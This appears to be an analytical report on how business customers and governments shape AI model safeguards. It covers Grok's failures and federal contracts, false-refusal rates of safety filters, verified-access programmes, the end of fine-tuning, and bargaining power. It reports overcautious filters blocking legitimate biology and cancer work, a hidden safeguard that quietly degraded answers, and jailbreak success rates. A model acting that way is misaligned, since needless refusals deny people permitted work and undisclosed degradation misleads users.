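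Some government specialists had advised caution. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's responsible AI team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety. The team's head resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. A team at GSA warned senior officials that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The National Security Agency had found particular security concerns with Grok in November 2024, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it.

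The GSA kept Grok off USAi, the platform where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns, according to people who spoke to the Journal. But its officials were ordered to display xAI's logo on the site. Grok was already missing from USAi in September 2025, so the images can't have been the original reason for keeping it off.

Senators sent the Pentagon questions, and more than 30 organisations asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. The Pentagon still added Grok to its GenAI.mil platform, but only on 31 August, although Hegseth had promised it for January, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*. ChatGPT was added the same day, so the delay may have had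 nothing to do with Grok's safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Microsoft begins selling Grok 3 |
| **8 July 2025** | **Grok posts antisemitic replies on X** |
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces its agreement with xAI |
| August 2025 | Microsoft limits Grok 4 to selected customers |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA signs an agreement for Grok 4 |
| 29 September 2025 | Microsoft opens Grok 4 to all Azure customers |
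| **29 December 2025 to 9 January 2026** | **Grok produces sexualised images on a large scale** |
| 12 January 2026 | Hegseth announces Grok for the Pentagon's networks |
| February 2026 | xAI agrees a deal for classified systems |
| April 2026 | xAI loses a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok goes live on GenAI.mil |

### Why the failures cost xAI so few contracts

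Customers could reassure themselves that they were buying a different product. The July instructions went to one account on X, and the images came mainly from a tool for the public. Federal agencies were buying language models for office work, and the Pentagon received a separate government version. This reasoning is sound for a fault in the instructions but weaker for a fault in the model itself, and GSA's team had warned that the model was generally compliant when nothing else restrained it.

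A reseller's filter can partly make up for weak safeguards, and so give customers less reason to press the developer to strengthen them. In its catalogue entry *grok-4-20-reasoning*, Microsoft rates Grok 4.20, a later model, as "less safe" than the other models it has evaluated and sells directly. It found a higher risk of hateful, sexual and violent content, and of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards. Microsoft still sells the model to any Azure customer. It requires customers to add safety instructions and use its content filter, but warns that these measures will probably not remove all the risks.

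The insurer could therefore buy Grok 4.20 for its claims desk if the model sorted claims well. It would have to do more of its own safety testing, and Microsoft's filter might block some descriptions of injuries. But as long as the filter worked, the insurer would have little reason to ask xAI for a safer model.

Price is a weaker explanation for why an agency would choose Grok. GSA's agreement lets an agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents, while OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 a year. Choosing Grok would therefore save an agency about a dollar, less than a few minutes of testing would cost. The low price makes Grok easy to try, but it gives an agency no reason to prefer it to a rival with stronger safeguards.

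Politics probably mattered more at the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted AI without a supplier's restrictions, and when he announced Grok he criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Weaker safeguards may be an advantage to such a customer. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, although the officials did not say whether its weaker safeguards helped.

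Many agencies didn't use Grok even after GSA made it available. In May 2026, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted more than 400 federal uses of AI that named a supplier. Only three involved Grok, while 234 involved OpenAI's technology. But the records were for 2025, so they predate any reaction to the January images, and Grok was available through GSA for only the last three months of that year.

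Quality is another explanation for the low numbers. A Pentagon source told Reuters that engineers at the Pentagon's research agency generally avoided Grok because it was "just not the best model out there". The Department of Veterans Affairs rejected a product built on Grok because it did not meet the department's requirements, but the person who described the decision didn't say whether those requirements concerned safety.

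### The missing evidence on private companies

No private company is publicly known to have suspended Grok or demanded new controls from xAI because of either episode. Some businesses adopted an xAI product afterwards. In September 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, launched a business version of Grok Bot, a service that carries out tasks on its own. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) says that thousands of organisations use it, including the server maker Supermicro and the software companies Legora and ServiceTitan. It doesn't say whether these organisations had used Grok during the episodes or asked about its safeguards.

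Netskope, a firm that monitors web traffic for thousands of corporate customers, provides the best figures on private-sector use. It told Reuters that the share of corporate users who used Grok had fallen from a peak of 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Reuters gives no date for the peak, so the fall could have begun before the images appeared. The figures also cover employees who use the chatbot, not companies that build products on the API.

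Downloads of the Grok app fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story*. These figures mostly reflect consumers. The free image tool may have inflated the January number, so part of the fall may be due to the tool's restriction rather than disapproval of the images.

xAI has not published the data needed to measure how private firms reacted. These data would include its monthly API sales by customer, cancellations and renewals after each episode, the reasons customers gave, and any requests they made for stronger filters.

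Even those records would miss companies that never signed up. Bug argues that the head of IT at a large bank is paying for a few years without trouble and will avoid a supplier that seems likely to cause a scandal. The chief executive of Egnyte, a business-software company, told Reuters that Grok's poor showing in government would be a "red flag" for some corporate buyers. Neither names a company that rejected Grok for this reason. If a bank did so without saying why, xAI would have lost a sale and might never have learned that a stronger safeguard could have won it.

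## Requests for looser filters, special access and custom models

Requests for looser limits are much easier to find than requests for stricter ones. No private company seems to have asked xAI publicly for a stricter Grok, but customers of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained openly about filters that block legitimate work. All three companies now make exceptions for some customers. Other customers wanted a model trained on their own data, but OpenAI is closing the service that let them train one themselves.

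### What false refusals cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version of a filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests. The filter also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

The 2026 version works in two stages. The first screens every exchange and needs little extra computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed while answering. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more computation. This classifier reads the question and answer together and decides whether to block. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without bothering the customer. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that it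 adds about 1% to computing costs.

If these filters blocked the insurer's 3,000 daily claims at the same average rates, the 2025 version would stop about 11 claims a day and the 2026 version one or two. At ten minutes each, staff would spend almost two hours a day on blocked claims with the older filter and about 15 minutes with the newer one. The insurer's rates would probably be lower than average, because few claims mention subjects such as nerve agents, while a biology laboratory would have a much higher share of its requests blocked.

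The filters on Fable 5 were far more intrusive. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* put the share of sessions that triggered them at under 5% on average. We can't compare this directly with 0.05%, because some of those blocks were correct and because a session contains many queries. If a session has 20 queries and the filter blocks each one with probability p, the chance of at least one block is

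1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If 0.05% of queries are blocked, then 1% of sessions will include a block, and if 0.26% are blocked, 5% of sessions will. These figures assume that blocks are random, but in practice they mostly affect customers who work close to a forbidden subject.

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, for instance, said that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger Fable 5's safeguards, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Other users objected to a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about developing advanced AI. After protests, Anthropic kept this safeguard but agreed to notify users whenever it applied.

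Anthropic has since loosened the filters several times. An August update led Fable to pass roughly 85% fewer biology requests to an older model, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed another fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

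Anthropic attributes part of September's fall to a change in the rules rather than to more accurate filters. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in software, which the filters previously blocked, though it still can't write programs that exploit them. The count of false positives also depends on what Anthropic intends to block. In August, Anthropic confirmed that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. A drug company would regard a blocked routine question as a false refusal, but Anthropic probably wouldn't count it as one.

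Filters can also make a model worse at work unrelated to the subject they block. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, which showed that the cybersecurity safeguards had lowered the model's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. A programmer who noticed this loss might well blame the model. After Fable 5 returned to sale in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent, but the classifier was actually sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

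### Adjustable filters at Microsoft

Microsoft lets customers adjust its filters themselves, within limits. Its filter for models on Azure rates the severity of violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and by default blocks medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can make the filter stricter, so that it also blocks low, or looser, so that it blocks only high. Customers can choose different settings for each category, and for prompts and answers.

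A customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or set it to "annotate only", which labels content without blocking it. According to Microsoft, only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. Changes to abuse monitoring, which looks for misuse of the service, require a separate application. Approval doesn't exempt the customer from Microsoft's code of conduct or remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

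The insurer may not need approval. An unofficial guide, calinl's *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, advises insurers to choose the lowest level of blocking for violence, sexual content and self-harm, and the medium level for hate. Most accident reports would then get through, though the filter might block a particularly gruesome one, which the insurer would have to send to a clerk.

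The remaining filter can be a serious problem for a small company whose whole product deals with sensitive subjects. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a start-up that had already set its filters to block only high-severity content. The filter still blocked a prompt in which the company could find no such content, even after staff had removed every passage that might have caused offence. The start-up asked Microsoft to lift the filters. Microsoft refused, gave the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

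This is only Bell's account, and outsiders can't check whether the prompt was harmless. But Microsoft's stated reason was the start-up's status as a customer, not the risk of its work. Microsoft may have a good motive for this rule, since it knows its managed customers better and can hold them to account more easily. Still, the rule leaves small customers with no way to make their case. Another customer, nonplasmic (2025), had complained about a similar refusal more than a year earlier in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* and wanted the filters "removed completely".

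### Verified access for security work

Filters often block requests from security firms because defenders use the same techniques as attackers. A security firm can use a short program that exploits a software flaw to show the owner that the flaw needs fixing, but an attacker can use the same program to break into somebody else's server. The request alone often doesn't show which the user intends, so OpenAI and Anthropic loosen their cybersecurity filters for customers whose identity and work they have checked.

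OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers a safer substitute, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions of the software. For a customer with Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, the same model writes the exploit and a demonstration server to try it on, but declines to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), also builds the tool for the live attack.

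Trusted access still blocks attempts to steal passwords, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. OpenAI also restricts it to approved staff doing internal security work, so a software firm can't build it into a product for its customers. OpenAI judges each applicant for GPT-5.5-Cyber on its identity, its intended use and how much it could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so a large contract doesn't guarantee access.

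Anthropic has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as they stood in early December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, individual researchers, maintainers of open-source software | Testing firms and in-house teams that simulate attacks | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
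| What Anthropic allows | Malware analysis, response to attacks, checking of flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing of exploits | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every access tier forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage. The usage policy and the biology filters still apply, so a hospital's security team can analyse malware but can't ask about dangerous biological viruses. Anthropic normally keeps the customer's data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

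Customers must meet some demanding conditions. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allows API keys, the long passwords most programs use to identify themselves to the service. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but has no recognised accreditation must show that it has been registered for a year and employs at least two certified testers. Even so, Anthropic reports that high demand is delaying reviews for this tier.

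In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it might refuse applicants whose main business wasn't defence or whose identity it couldn't confirm. It was also more cautious about firms that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, although it had loosened limits for such customers in Claude Gov.

Firms that sell security products want to extend their access to their own customers. NopSec, which builds its platform on Claude, said that verified status let the platform bypass default blocks on legitimate work. Anthropic's current rules allow only internal use by default, and a firm needs separate approval for each product or service. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for services in which the firm's own staff operated the model. By December it also considered defensive products, provided that customers couldn't write their own prompts,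 direct the model in other ways or see its raw output.

The insurer's security team could probably get Defense Access within days, but that wouldn't help claims clerks when a policyholder's account of a ransomware attack triggered the filter. The clerks don't do security work, and the systems under attack belong to policyholders. Verified access is for specialists, so an ordinary business with occasional false refusals still has to wait for the developer to improve the filter for everyone.

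### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic also gives the version with looser safeguards its own name, Mythos. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the pair before them, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 is more permissive in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. The 5.2 versions work the same way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A customer therefore can't get looser safeguards just by paying more.

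OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained mainly to be more permissive. A customer moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber would need to retest its work because the new model was trained differently. A customer moving from Fable to Mythos keeps the same weights, but it should still retest the requests that Fable passed to an older model.

In June, cozypet pointed out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that nobody could buy a version of Mythos with every safeguard off. Mythos 5 lifted the cybersecurity filters but kept the biology ones, and Anthropic planned a biology programme that would do the reverse. Access programmes also can't undo limits that come from training. Anthropic held back some of the model's AI research skills when it trained version 5.2, and Fable and Mythos share that training.

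Biologists waited longer than security firms for a general programme, though by May 2025 Anthropic was giving some users models without its weapons classifiers after checking their organisation and its security by hand. In 2026, Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects affected by the biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. That August, it enrolled the first participants in a life-science programme for Mythos-class models, and it had expanded the programme by November. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

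Two other arrangements give customers part of what they want without loosening the model's filters. Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws. They get the results of the more capable configuration but can't use it for other purposes. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards addresses objections to Anthropic's 30-day retention of data. Automated monitoring still checks for misuse, but the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the firms testing it, according to Help Net Security. If Anthropic found the insurer eligible, the insurer could use the model without breaking its promise to claimants about their medical details.

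### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

Customers that want to change more than how often a model refuses may pay to fine-tune it. OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and said that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In a 2025 report for businesses, the company compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and called fine-tuning "the tailored option", according to Tessl.

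OpenAI then began to close the service in stages, according to its list of deprecations. Since 7 May 2026, it has not let organisations that had never fine-tuned a model start doing so. On 2 July, it stopped accepting training jobs from customers that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to train new fine-tuned models. Existing ones will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

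Under that last rule, if the insurer waited until 5 January to train a new fine-tune of GPT-4.1, it could use the result for only nine days, because OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 on 14 January. Customers had few other models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were open to ordinary fine-tuning, and only o4-mini to fine-tuning that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI scheduled fine-tunes of o4-mini and of the smallest GPT-4.1 model to end even earlier, on 23 October 2026. Another participant expected six months' notice for the rest, but OpenAI gave about three.

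*Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the closure because newer models follow instructions and formats so well that written prompts are now cheaper and faster for most of the same work. The article also describes maintenance work that customers tend to overlook, comparing a fine-tune to a private copy of somebody else's software, whose owner must redo their changes whenever the original is updated. The insurer could reuse its old claims as training data for a new base model, but it would have to repeat the training, testing and approval.

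Not every customer accepted the explanation. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer that used a fine-tune of GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and retrieved documents couldn't produce a consistent personality. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suggested that OpenAI wanted to save money and said the closure hurt "the main appeal" of its services. A participant in the longer thread guessed that OpenAI was short of chips. Both guesses are compatible with OpenAI's stated reason, because if most customers can manage with prompts, a service for the rest may not be worth the hardware.

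The evidence of demand is weak on both sides. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from the company selling the service, and they cover models trained, not models in use. They imply that a typical organisation had trained dozens, so many were presumably experiments. OpenAI's rule about 60 days without use also suggests that some customers trained models and then abandoned them. Commentators who play down fine-tuning can have a commercial interest too. Tessl, which reported that frontier models had reduced the need for fine-tuning, sells tools that check code written by AI agents against a team's standards, which is a way to shape results without retraining the model.

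The customers wanted a particular style, a reliable format or a return on what they had spent, and none of them mentioned safeguards in these complaints. But further training can weaken the safeguards a developer has trained into a model.

The insurer would still have several ways to adapt a model to its claims, but they would last for different lengths of time:

| Method | What the insurer can shape | How long it lasts |
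|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples for a hosted model | The prompt | Until the developer retires the model |
| Existing fine-tune of GPT-4.1 at OpenAI | The training data | Until 14 January 2027 |
| Existing fine-tune of GPT-4.1 at Microsoft | The training data | Until October 2027, under the May 2026 schedule |
| Fine-tune of a downloaded open-weight model | Weights, prompts and filters | As long as the insurer runs it |

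To replace its fine-tuned model with a prompt, the insurer would have to run both on the same claims and compare the results. OpenAI's platform for such tests was due to close on 30 November 2026, and the company directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

### Open-weight models

The insurer can download an open-weight model and keep it for as long as it likes, because the developer cannot withdraw the copy. It can also add its own filter and decide when to change the model or the filter. If it uses a hosting company instead, it needs the host to promise to keep the model, because a host can drop an open-weight model from its catalogue just as OpenAI can retire GPT-5.

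This independence costs money. Suppose the insurer pays $60,000 a year for a hosted model, and a rented machine that can run an open-weight model costs $6 an hour. Running the machine day and night would cost $52,560 a year. A second machine, in case the first fails, would bring the total to $105,120, before wages for maintenance staff. The insurer pays for the hosted model by use, while the machines cost the same however much it uses them. A firm with ten times as many claims might pay $600,000 for the hosted model but need only a few more machines, so renting machines could easily be cheaper for a large customer.

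The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones in general ability. For a narrow task such as sorting claims, the gap may be small or absent, and the insurer can measure it on its 5,000 old claims. But even a small gap can be expensive. If staff accepted 93% of the open-weight model's choices and 95% of the hosted model's, they would have to correct 60 more of the 3,000 daily claims with the open-weight model. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, the extra corrections would cost $100,000 over 250 working days, more than the insurer paid for the hosted model.

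The insurer would also take over work that the developer used to do. If researchers found a way round the model's safeguards, the developer could no longer add a classifier for the insurer. This risk is modest for a claims desk with no public users. For the chat assistant that talks to policyholders, the insurer would need its own filters and somebody to maintain them, and it would again have to decide how many false refusals to tolerate.

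### Exceptions and the pressure to loosen the model for everyone

Customers with the strongest complaints have less reason to demand changes to the model everybody uses if the developer gives them a version that works for them. Some evidence supports this. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that Claude's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and that Anthropic approved the researcher within three hours. It called the block "the right call". Reclaim Security welcomed its acceptance because its team could work "without fighting default safeguards", and did not ask Anthropic to lift those safeguards for others.

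Verified firms may even gain from strict safeguards on the public model, because they can offer something that unverified competitors can't. That advantage would disappear if Anthropic dropped the filters for everyone. No verified firm seems to have defended the filters on these grounds, but none has an obvious commercial reason to attack them. Their announcements of verified status are marketing, though, and a firm would be unlikely to criticise Anthropic while announcing a favour from it.

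Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, which also has verified access, was less relaxed about the safeguards. He complained that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", according to SecurityBrief US. He was praising the verification programme, but his argument could also justify looser filters for all defenders, including those too small to qualify.

Exceptions may also weaken the complaints of customers who don't get them, much as lorries drew the loudest critics away from Hirschman's railways. A bank's security team or a well-known research institute can explain precisely what a filter gets wrong, and the developer has reason to listen. Once they have exceptions, the customers still affected are those like Bell's start-up, or a claims desk that loses a few cases a day and never reports them.

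Yet Anthropic kept loosening the public model's filters while it expanded its exceptions. If exceptions relieved the pressure to loosen those filters, they should have loosened less in cybersecurity, where verified access was widely available, than in biology, where few customers had it until the autumn. Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, while cuts of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the biology blocks. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic counted false positives in one case and all blocks in others, and because its biology filters were very broad to begin with. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions they caught "sometimes comically" broad.

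The same commentator argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public without strict filters, so customers should compare losing Fable in 5% of sessions with using the older Opus in all of them. This is a good reason to accept a strict filter at launch, but it becomes less persuasive later. If Anthropic could halve the blocks within months and keep the safeguards as robust as it claims, many of those blocks were never necessary.

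Anthropic had promised from the start to reduce false alarms, and it could count them without waiting for complaints. It also loses revenue on some of them, because it doesn't charge for certain refused requests. The filters might therefore have loosened at about the same pace even without exceptions or protests. To separate these causes, outsiders would need the number of complaints from each industry before and after its customers could apply for special access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published those figures.

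## How much bargaining power business customers have

How seriously a developer should take a customer's threat to leave depends on how much each would lose if the customer left.

### A simple model of leaving and giving way

A customer can credibly threaten to leave when

loss from the change > switching cost

A hypothetical freight company uses a hosted model to answer shippers' questions. The developer adds a filter that makes the model wrongly refuse more of them, which will cost the company $0.8 million in staff time over the year before it next plans to replace the model. Moving to another developer now would cost $1.5 million, or $0.7 million more than staying, so the developer can expect the company to stay even though it has good reason to complain.

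Leaving would pay if the company had to live with the filter for two years, because the refusals would then cost $1.6 million. It could also pay if the developer retires the old model, because the company must then test a replacement anyway. If moving to the developer's own successor, which has the same filter, would cost $0.9 million and moving to a rival would cost $1.5 million, choosing the rival would add only $0.6 million, less than the cost of a year of false refusals. Customers' threats to leave are therefore most credible around a retirement date.

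The developer makes a different comparison. It has a commercial reason to keep the old behaviour when

number of accounts × added chance that each leaves × yearly margin per account > yearly cost of keeping the old behaviour

Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping an old snapshot running costs $3 million a year. Each account that uses it brings in $1 million after the cost of serving that account, and has a 10% chance of leaving if the developer retires the snapshot. Retiring it would therefore lose the developer an expected $100,000 per account, so it needs 30 accounts to justify the cost of keeping it. With only 12, it would retire the snapshot even if all 12 objected.

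Going without a new filter means accepting the harm and legal risk that the filter should prevent. If the developer valued that harm and risk at $50 million a year, it would give up the filter only if it would otherwise lose at least 500 accounts worth $100,000 a year each. Customers therefore have much less power over a safeguard against a serious danger than over a model's retirement date.

The developer has to guess how likely customers are to leave. A customer that already runs part of its work on a rival's model should worry the developer more than one that only complains.

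### Large and small accounts

Anthropic filed for a public share sale on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus gives unusually detailed figures on how much it depends on its customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, including more than 1,900 that brought in at least $1 million and about 250 that brought in at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra, a research site for investors, reports that customers above $100,000 contributed 74% of revenue over 12 months and about 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest.

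Computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). If the other 45% of every account's payments were margin, the invented $3 million snapshot would need this many customers, each with a 10% chance of leaving:

| Customer | Yearly payments | Yearly margin | Customers needed |
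|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer with the claims desk | $60,000 | $27,000 | 1,112 |
| An account in the example above | $2.2 million | $1 million | 30 |
| An account at the $10 million mark | $10 million | $4.5 million | 7 |
| An average top-five customer | About $2.2 billion | About $1 billion | 1 |

These margins are rough. Some of the computing goes into training new models, so the margin on an ordinary account is probably above 45%, while the largest customers may have negotiated discounts. But the differences in size are large enough that the ranking would still hold. A 0.3% chance of losing one average top-five customer would justify the cost of the snapshot.

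The insurer is in the opposite position to the freight company. In its imagined dispute with OpenAI, the filter cost it $90,000 a year in staff time. If three people paid $40 an hour spent three months preparing a replacement, switching would cost about $62,000, so the insurer could credibly threaten to leave. But OpenAI would lose only $27,000 a year. A customer this small has bargaining power only if more than a thousand others share its complaint, and it has no easy way to find them.

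Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), but none provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) still attributes about a fifth of revenue to two clients, "widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft", but Anthropic has not confirmed who they are.

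A fast-growing developer can also lose many dissatisfied customers without its revenue falling. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those that had cut back or left. This growth may help explain why Anthropic's retirement notices have stayed close to the 60-day minimum.

Customer dissatisfaction can still slow a developer's growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and to Fable 5's data-retention rule. A strong new model from OpenAI and seasonal effects may also have contributed. Anthropic is now testing storage that customers control. If it is doing so because it lost sales, then customers with enough money at stake changed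 how a safeguard worked without removing it.

Comparable recent figures for OpenAI are not public. According to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025), OpenAI said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, so a business customer probably mattered less to OpenAI than to Anthropic at the time. OpenAI's business sales have grown a great deal since.

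### What it costs to change supplier

No company is known to have published a measured cost of moving its work from one developer's model to another's, so the $1.5 million in the example is not based on real data. In *Anthropic Has No Moat*, software developer Lasn (2026) argues that nothing keeps Anthropic's customers from leaving and claims that they can swap a model in an afternoon.

Lasn's estimate of an afternoon is fair for a programmer who judges the results by eye. Changing the model name and request format often takes no longer than that, especially in a product built to use several models. A firm that must show a supervisor its tests would need more time. The insurer would have to repeat its tests and approval, and the bank with the 12-week validation would need most of a quarter.

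Anthropic's prospectus offers only limited evidence that customers move easily between models. More than 80% of last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, but revenue had also grown about 3.6-fold in two quarters. If customers had put all their additional spending on new models and left every existing task where it was, new models would account for about 72% of revenue. To reach 80%, customers would have needed to move only about 29% of their earlier spending. These moves were also between Claude models, which is easier than changing developer.

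Better evidence of freedom to switch comes from customers that use several suppliers at once. Vercel, a platform that gives programmers access to many developers' models, reported that open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Customers were apparently sending large volumes of cheap work to open models and paying for Claude where it made a difference. But Vercel's customers have chosen a platform that makes switching easy, so a typical bank or insurer is probably slower to switch.

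Surveys, however, suggest that many businesses depend heavily on their main AI supplier. ITPro reported that a Zapier survey of 500 American executives found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects a business to many services, so it benefits when executives worry about relying on one. A sudden shutdown is also harder to handle than a planned move, which the same firms might manage in three months.

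Customers that do threaten to leave seem to do so mostly over price. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI had made a much larger cut in July. A developer can give way more easily on price than on a model's behaviour, because a lower price can keep thousands of customers with different complaints, while offering an old snapshot keeps only the customers who want it.

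### Scarce computing capacity and long commitments

When a customer leaves, the developer's loss depends on whether it can sell the freed computing capacity to someone else. The loss may be more or less than the account's margin, which is the figure assumed in the model so far.

Losing the account that pays $2.2 million a year and costs $1.2 million to serve would cost the developer nothing if other customers were waiting to buy the same capacity at the same price. If nobody else wanted the capacity and the developer had already committed to pay for the chips, it would lose the whole $2.2 million. In that case, 14 accounts rather than 30 would be enough to justify the $3 million snapshot.

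Parts of 2026 looked more like a shortage. *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by Forrester, a firm that advises business buyers, says that Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models, which frustrated many of them. A developer that has to ration its product has little reason to worry about one customer using less of it.

That could reverse if demand weakened. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Its customers, however, mostly pay for what they use. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could put heavy pressure on margins if customer demand slows. Customers would then have more bargaining power than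 their contracts suggest, because Anthropic would need almost any revenue that helped pay for idle chips.

Some customers have made leaving more expensive by committing to spend a minimum amount. If the freight company still owed $0.5 million under such a commitment, leaving would cost it $2 million instead of $1.5 million. The best time to ask for notice of changes or a limit on false refusals is therefore before signing, when the developer still wants the commitment.

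### Cloud companies as resellers, suppliers and owners

Many business customers buy AI models through another company rather than from the developer. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro. Amazon and Google have also invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, and they supply its computing capacity and sell competing models.

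Buying through a cloud platform could in principle help small customers. A thousand insurers that buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock can't easily act together, but Amazon could negotiate for all of them, and Anthropic would find it hard to ignore Amazon. Buying through Bedrock also makes it easier to leave Claude, since the customer can choose another model there without approving a new supplier or signing a new contract.

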